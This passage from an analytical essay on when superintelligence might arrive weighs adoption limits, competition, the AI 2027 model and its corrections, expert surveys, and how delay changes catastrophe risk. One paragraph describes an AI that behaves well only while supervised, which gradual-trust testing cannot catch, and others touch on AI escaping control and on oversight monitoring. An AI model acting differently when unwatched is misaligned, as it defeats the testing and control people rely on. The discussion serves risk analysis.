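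### AI companies as their own customers

An AI company can use a new model for its own research as soon as it works, without waiting for hospitals, courts or factories to adopt it. Its staff know the technology well, and a failed experiment wastes chips and time but doesn't injure a patient. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, suggests that this kind of adoption can be very fast. An intelligence explosion would require only a handful of companies to adopt AI this way.

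The 2025 guide answers that better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the AI system. This is a good argument against expecting sudden changes in medicine or law. It is much weaker against the forecast that a company will build superintelligence, because most of the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe, such as licensing rules and old working habits, don't hinder the company.

Their stronger reply is that AI can't yet do the whole job. Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The researchers plan to repeat the test as models improve. Unreliability also slows research inside a company, since an unnoticed error early in a long project can ruin everything that follows. But a company can run many projects at once and keep the few that succeed, if it can identify them.

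Internal use also complicates a central claim of the framework, that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it rather than when they develop it. Agents that write a company's software and help train its next model are already deployed in an important job. If such agents are dangerous, the danger begins before any customer uses them, and slow adoption elsewhere does not protect against it.

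### Risks that need wide adoption, and risks that don't

Slow adoption gives people time to deal with medical errors, mass unemployment and growing dependence on AI. These problems increase with use, so early cases can serve as a warning. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives a more extreme example, in which a single AI agent controls almost every consumer device and destroys data around the world. That could happen only after nearly everyone had adopted the agent.

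Criminals and terrorists, however, can do harm with AI without going through the slow process of organisational adoption, as Kapoor and Narayanan accepted in May 2026. Attackers can also put up with unreliable tools. If an AI breaks into a computer system only 5 per cent of the time, an attacker who tries 100 independent systems has a 99.4 per cent chance of getting into at least one. Unreliability is a bigger obstacle with biological weapons, since each attempt takes materials and laboratory work and could attract the police.

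Kapoor and Narayanan rely on society's resilience for protection against attackers. Defenders can use AI to find and fix weaknesses in their own computers, for instance, and companies that sell DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. But many defenders are hospitals, utilities and government offices, which tend to adopt new technology slowly, so slow diffusion could make these attacks more dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest heavily in resilience, but admit that governments have been reluctant to do so.

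An AI that tried to escape human control would also need less adoption than the framework suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations test systems on minor work before trusting them with anything important. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down long before it ran a factory. Gradual trust protects well against a careless system but poorly against one that behaves well only while watched. Close supervision of Utah's first 500 patients could reveal bad prescribing, but it could not reveal an AI that would change its behaviour once supervision was relaxed.

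Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, noting that developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to detect deception. They also doubt that AI will greatly outperform people who use AI themselves, except in a few activities such as chess. Mathematics now looks like another exception, since most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, and the person contributed mainly the question.

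A government could also use AI to seize or keep power, and only its army and police would need to adopt the technology. The 2025 essay leaves military AI out of its analysis, so its reassuring conclusions don't cover this case.

### Whether competition erodes caution

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies often compete by neglecting safety, as steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers did until regulation made them bear more of the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI companies will behave better where customers and regulators punish failure. Their main example is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo did well, Cruise lost its licence and closed, and Uber sold its self-driving unit.

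The example depends on crashes being easy to see and to blame on someone. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media went differently, because its harms are hard to trace to any one company's product and regulators acted slowly. Mistakes in an AI company's own research are even harder for outsiders to see. METR had unusual access to Anthropic, but the public received a heavily redacted report.

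Competition can also weaken human oversight directly. The essay itself says that when a person must approve every action, approval tends to become a formality or the company loses business to a less safe rival. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer audits, automatic shutdowns and monitoring that calls in a person only when something looks wrong. These methods are cheaper, so competing companies are more likely to keep them, but they work only if the monitoring detects the failures that matter.

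Countries may have less reason to compete in this way, because a badly tested medical AI mostly harms the country that uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with nuclear power, which never had an equivalent of the nuclear arms race. They wrote in 2025 that the rivalry between the United States and China was mainly about developing models, and that they saw no similar rush to adopt AI carelessly. President Trump's speech to the United Nations in September 2026 fits that description. He told world leaders that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins", as quoted by Sinha (2026) in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*.

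A race to develop AI is still enough to threaten the caution that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. When AI does the research, a company that wants to develop its next model faster has to give its current model more work and more freedom. A hospital can probably wait another year for better evidence without losing much to its rivals, but the same delay could put an AI company a whole generation of models behind.

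## How forecasts have treated these limits, and what delay does to risk

To predict when superintelligence will arrive, a forecaster has to quantify these limits. Leaving one out amounts to assuming that it won't matter. The best-known forecasts of the past six years differ widely in which limits they include, and their dates for roughly similar milestones range from 2027 to mid-century.

### Biological anchors

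Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, produced the most influential early forecast in 2020. It was a date for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra worked in four steps:

1. Estimate how much compute it would take to train such an AI with the algorithms of 2020, using comparisons with biology.
2. Estimate how quickly better algorithms would reduce that amount.
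3. Estimate how quickly cheaper chips and bigger budgets would increase the largest training run anyone could afford.
4. Find the year in which the affordable amount overtakes the required amount.

The biological comparisons, or anchors, ranged from about 10²⁴ operations for 30 years of human learning, assuming a brain does perhaps 10¹⁵ a second, to perhaps 10⁴¹ for all the nervous systems in evolutionary history together. Cotra gave most weight to cases in between, in which developers train a neural network that does about as much computation as a brain. Her median date was about 2050.

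Training compute was the main limit in this forecast, and the predicted date depended on the ability to pay for it. The calculation did not separately account for experiments, researchers' time, or AI that speeds up its own development.

Cotra's forecast was most wrong about algorithmic progress. She assumed that the compute needed for a given result would halve every two to three years, which would make algorithms about 16 times as efficient after a decade. If efficiency instead triples each year, one of the lower recent estimates, they become about 59,000 times as efficient. Scott Alexander said on his blog Astral Codex Ten that her other inputs had been more or less correct. Only one study of algorithmic progress existed when Cotra did the work, and she rounded its result down. Alexander thought the forecast would have been far too late even if she had rounded up.

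One reader suspected that social pressure had settled Cotra's answer in advance, and that if she had used a higher figure for algorithms, she would have used lower figures elsewhere. The reader pointed out that when Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in 2022, she listed about five changes, and none was simply faster algorithmic progress. Alexander had looked into this suspicion and come to doubt it. Outsiders can't settle the question, but the reader was right that a model with this many judgement calls can produce a wide range of dates.

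Epoch AI later built a similar model, the Direct Approach, which replaced the biological comparisons with measured relationships between compute and performance. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the model's default settings gave a median of 2036, though Epoch's staff did not present that as their own view.

### The timetable in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) treats research labour, rather than the cost of a training run, as the main constraint. In its scenario, AI takes over programming in early 2027, then the rest of AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year. In a note added in November 2025, the team explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were later. Eli Lifland, a member of the team, said in the AXRP episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline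 was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. He also said they had accepted that a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one.

One of the team's methods for dating the "superhuman coder" extrapolated METR's time horizon. It used the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, which was about 15 minutes in early 2025, and assumed that this length would double in about four and a half months. In roughly 40 per cent of simulations the doubling time stayed constant, and in another 40 per cent each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before. The forecasters also had to choose the horizon that would count as superhuman. One chose a month and a half of work and Lifland chose ten years. With 2,000 working hours in a year, and before any allowance for AI speeding up research, the central values give these times:

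| Horizon required | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work | 73 months | 37 months |
| Unlimited | never | 45 months |

If doubling times shrink, choosing ten years instead of six weeks changes the date by only eight months. The last row is the sum of the series, which is 4.5 months divided by 0.1, or 45 months.

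The model then accounted for AI's help with research by averaging the speed of algorithmic progress with the speed of compute growth, which it held at the normal rate. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, overall progress would therefore be 5.5 times as fast. According to a defence of this approach reproduced in Scene Wiki's *AI 2027*, about half of AI's improvement since 2020 came from better algorithms, so a tenfold gain there would yield about a fivefold gain overall without extra chips.

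The averaging accounts for slow growth in training compute, but it doesn't establish that algorithms could improve ten times as fast when researchers have no additional chips for experiments. The team expected smarter researchers to get more from the same chips, which is plausible, but the size of that effect was a judgement.

### Errors and disagreements

In June 2025 titotal, the physicist who had examined the case for nanobots, went through the model's equations and code. Some of the resulting criticisms concerned plain mistakes:

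- A widely shared graph of the predicted time horizon did not come from the model. Lifland checked it against real simulations and agreed that it was unrepresentative.
- The equation for AI's help with research implied that progress had sped up by more than half since 2022. One of the forecasters had put the figure at 3 to 30 per cent.
- The team described fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, but the simulations used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland said the curve had informed those choices.

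The shrinking doubling times are disputed. titotal pointed out that the horizon becomes infinite on the same schedule whatever its starting value. Someone who changed that value from 15 minutes to 15 *nanoseconds* still got a median of 2035 for the superhuman coder. titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data equally well, and by 2030 one reached infinity while the other reached a horizon of only a few months.

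Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal, paid a $500 bounty and promised corrections. But they defended their main assumption that doublings should get easier at some point, arguing that an AI able to do a century of work would need few new skills to do a thousand years of it. Even without that assumption, they put the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 at more than 10 per cent. They also thought that forecasters have to use judgement where data is missing, and that publishing the least bad model lets others improve on it.

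That is a fair defence of publishing a rough model, but the model's output is still little more than a statement of what its makers believed, because 11 data points couldn't determine so many inputs. Lifland seems to have known this. His own median was 2030 when the model gave December 2028, because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found. An updated version gave medians of 2029 and 2030, with a 25 to 40 per cent chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

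The faulty graph also affected how people later judged the forecast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the actual time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model, but only 0.66 times the pace shown on the graph.

### How the forecast moved in 2026

The team's forecasts first moved later, then earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work.

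By August the team had found a better yardstick than the time horizon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) starts from how many times faster AI makes programmers, subtracts one, and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. If the speed-up is *u* now and has to reach *U*, with a doubling time of *T*, the wait is:

$$t = T\,\log_2\frac{U-1}{u-1}$$

Kokotajlo's central values were a speed-up of 2 now and 20 at the automated coder, with a doubling time of five months. These values put the automated coder 21 months away, in about May 2028. With the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in April and a doubling time of three and a half months, the wait is nine months. With the lowest current speed-up Kokotajlo considered, 1.04, and the original doubling time, it is almost four years. Most of the disagreement about the date therefore comes from the current speed-up, which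 companies could measure today.

The same update added the time needed to retrain an AI with new algorithms, which the forecasting model had left out, and this made the fastest takeoffs less likely. The model still assumed that data would improve in step with algorithms. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, allowed for unknown steps that have to happen in sequence, but only in a quarter of his simulations. In those, he set a minimum of six months between the automated coder and AI better than top experts.

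METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI's help alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Even their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months before, had given that less than a 4 per cent chance. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive before 2028.

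The team's simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When the team kept only the runs of its main model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. That median deserves little weight because it comes from unusual runs of a model that had just failed a test, and the team couldn't say with any confidence why it had failed.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks the team changed its view too much. METR's evidence is about automating AI research, but many sceptics doubt the step from an automated researcher to an AI that is good at everything, because the data this step needs from other fields may be missing. He also expects that Anthropic gave its more productive researchers extra chips. In the model he uses, doubling the usual growth rate of experiment compute would by itself make progress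 1.24 times as fast.

In the most original argument, Tadepalli restates the reported speed-ups as choices. In the same model, if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers than its AI. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median respondent would give up 40 per cent of their colleagues, or 30 per cent of their compute, to avoid going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3. The comparison is a little unfair, because GPT-5.2 was already useful and OpenAI is a different company, but people may think harder about a question on losing colleagues than about one they answer with an emoji. If the true speed-up for programmers were 1.3, the August formula would put the automated coder in early 2029, nine months later than it does with Kokotajlo's central values.

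### Present positions

The largest regular survey gives much later dates than *AI 2027*. In spring 2026, the panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* forecast when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that it happens this century, the median AI expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, said 2047. This milestone is easier than superintelligence, so the panel and the *AI 2027* team disagree by more than the difference between their dates.

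The panel answered before most of this year's mathematical results and before METR's report. Its members also disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same panel, found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between people and half from each person's own uncertainty.

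Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is a sceptic who has seen the recent evidence. He debated Kokotajlo in late November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50 per cent. Erdil said they differed mainly in how much they believed in a software-only explosion. He doesn't think there is enough evidence that the loop would continue through many orders of magnitude before it stalled. Kokotajlo expects that faster research would quickly remove weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data.

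| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Beats 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | median 2050, if this century |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | median 2047, if this century |
| Erdil | Explosion yields AI better than any expert before 2029 | about 20% |
| Erdil | Full automation | median 2040 |
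| Kokotajlo | Explosion yields AI better than any expert before 2029 | more than 50% |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | by 2030 |

Several people who take an explosion seriously are less confident than Kokotajlo. Davidson thinks the evidence could still go either way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

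The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the most striking change to his forecast. He had once argued that an intelligence explosion would need AI to be widely deployed first, and earlier this year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote that he now expects it by 2030, and possibly next year. Besides mathematics, his evidence included the use of coding agents by OpenAI's heaviest internal users, which rose from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic also reported that Claude was leading more than 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Both figures measure how much the companies use AI, but they don't show how much faster it makes them.

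Sceptics replied that most of the work is in choosing the right measure of progress. If researchers reward a model for a poor stand-in for intelligence, it will learn to score well without becoming more useful. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) offered several measures that he thinks would be hard to cheat, including how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He added that methods often spread beyond their first use, as the transformer did after its inventors built it for translation.

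Patel also answered the objection about data with an experiment. He and a Princeton student compared public training sets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. Most of the data improvements came from filtering text and generating synthetic text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields. If so, automated researchers could do it too.

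This is a good answer for the stage in which a model learns from text. It doesn't help much with skills that nobody has written down, because there are no records to filter. The video game test is more relevant, since an AI that learned new games as quickly as people do would need far fewer records.

### Predictions that have come due

Forecasters who expected slow progress have done badly on mathematics. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI reached that standard in July 2025. That autumn, the median expert in the survey by Murphy and colleagues gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. If the chance were the same every year, it would be about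 6 per cent for the first year. AI settled one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, within a year.

Those who expected fast progress have also missed dates. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions and marked four as failures. The failures were Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, the Anthropic head's that AI would write 90 per cent of code, and the OpenAI head's that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The fifth prediction, about the Olympiad medal, was marked as a success.

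In a list of hits and misses, a prediction that comes true six months late counts the same as one that never comes true. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked at the size of the errors over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to 18 months.

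*AI 2027* came out in between. In February 2026 its authors judged that measurable progress was at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and by August they put it at 70 to 90 per cent. *AI 2027* had predicted a best score of 85 per cent on a standard programming test in mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65 per cent figure relied heavily on benchmarks and data-centre construction. AI's contribution to research, which matters most to the forecast, was at only 17 per cent of the predicted level. By November the authors thought this contribution was ahead of schedule. Some of that reversal is real progress, but such a large swing in nine months also shows that nobody can measure AI's contribution to research well.

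One forecaster at Redwood Research has described an error that helps explain the pattern. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the estimated chance of full automation of AI research before 2028. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* later reported that AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check was about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. The forecaster had expected it to be four times longer. On randomly chosen work inside AI companies, the horizon was two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. The horizon was therefore around 50 times longer on easily checked software tasks than on ordinary company work.

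Forecasters who expect slow progress have made their worst errors about problems whose solutions can be checked quickly and reliably, while those who expect fast progress have made theirs mostly about whole jobs. AI research includes plenty of both kinds of work, so neither group's record is a safe guide to when machines will take over AI research.

Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If Erdil's predictions have come true by the end of 2027 and humans still lead research, Kokotajlo's view will have lost a good deal of support.

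### From slower to safer

People often assume that if superintelligence comes more slowly, the danger is smaller. A simple calculation shows what that depends on. Let *p* be the probability of a fast intelligence explosion, *a* the chance of catastrophe if there is one, and *b* the chance of catastrophe otherwise. The total risk is:

$$\text{risk} = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the risk is 30 per cent with a fast explosion (*a*) and 10 per cent without one (*b*). If the probability of a fast explosion (*p*) is 50 per cent, the total risk is 20 per cent. If someone lowers *p* to 20 per cent because of the engineering limits, which is roughly the gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil, the total risk falls to 14 per cent. That is a reduction of less than a third, and more than half of the remaining risk comes from futures without a fast explosion.

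The benefit depends on how much worse a fast explosion is:

| Risk if fast | Risk otherwise | Total if *p* = 50% | Total if *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 26% |
| 30% | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| 30% | 25% | 27.5% | 26% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Someone who thinks any superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone belongs near the bottom of this table, with higher numbers in both columns. Evidence about chips or experiments would change when that person expects the catastrophe, but would hardly change how likely they think it is.

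There are good reasons to think a fast explosion is worse. Suppose a company needs three months to test a new model thoroughly. If research is running at ten times today's pace, the company's next systems will be two and a half years of ordinary progress ahead when the tests finish. At twice today's pace, they will be six months ahead. Slower progress also means more people see an AI's failures before its successor replaces it. The essay *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* calls it "great news" if AI can become generally superintelligent only through slow deployment.

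An intelligence explosion can come later without being slower. If a lack of research judgement holds up automation until 2035 and an equally fast explosion follows, people get eight more years to prepare but no more time during the dangerous period. If each year of preparation removed a tenth of the remaining risk, a 30 per cent risk would fall to about 13 per cent, but it would stay at 30 per cent if nobody used the time.

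Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher share human goals, and that China could probably steal the recipe for training one. They want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Better security and working methods of verification would take years to put in place, so even a delay of two or three years could be valuable. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. One reason to wait before pausing is that people do not yet understand what is at stake, and seeing more capable AI might convince them. But waiting for that evidence leaves them less time to act on it.

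The effect of a delay on risk also depends on its cause. If poor judgement holds AI back while the world's stock of chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, automated researchers would start three years later with about 16 times the compute for running copies and testing ideas. The intelligence explosion could then be faster than if it had started earlier. A delay caused by a shortage of chips doesn't have this drawback. After three years, more companies and countries may also be close to the lead, which would make any agreement to slow down harder to reach.

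Waiting also has risks, because existing AI can help people do harm. If those harms brought a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, ten years of waiting would carry a total risk of almost 10 per cent. In the example with 30 and 10 per cent, that would be more than the six points gained from a lower chance of a fast explosion. Slower progress would help only if people also made the waiting period safer.

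Mowshowitz concludes from the uncertainty about timing that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it fails when superintelligence takes longer. He has seen no plan likely to make superintelligence go well if someone built it in 2027.

Late dates also explain less of the disagreement about risk than one might expect. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050. It contrasts this with an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a 25 per cent chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Suppose the experts are right that AI has about an even chance of outperforming most professionals by 2050, and that a catastrophe can happen only if it does. Their 2 per cent estimate then implies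 a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives by 2050. Timing therefore accounts for a factor of two, and the remaining sixfold difference comes from disagreement about what AI would do once it existed.
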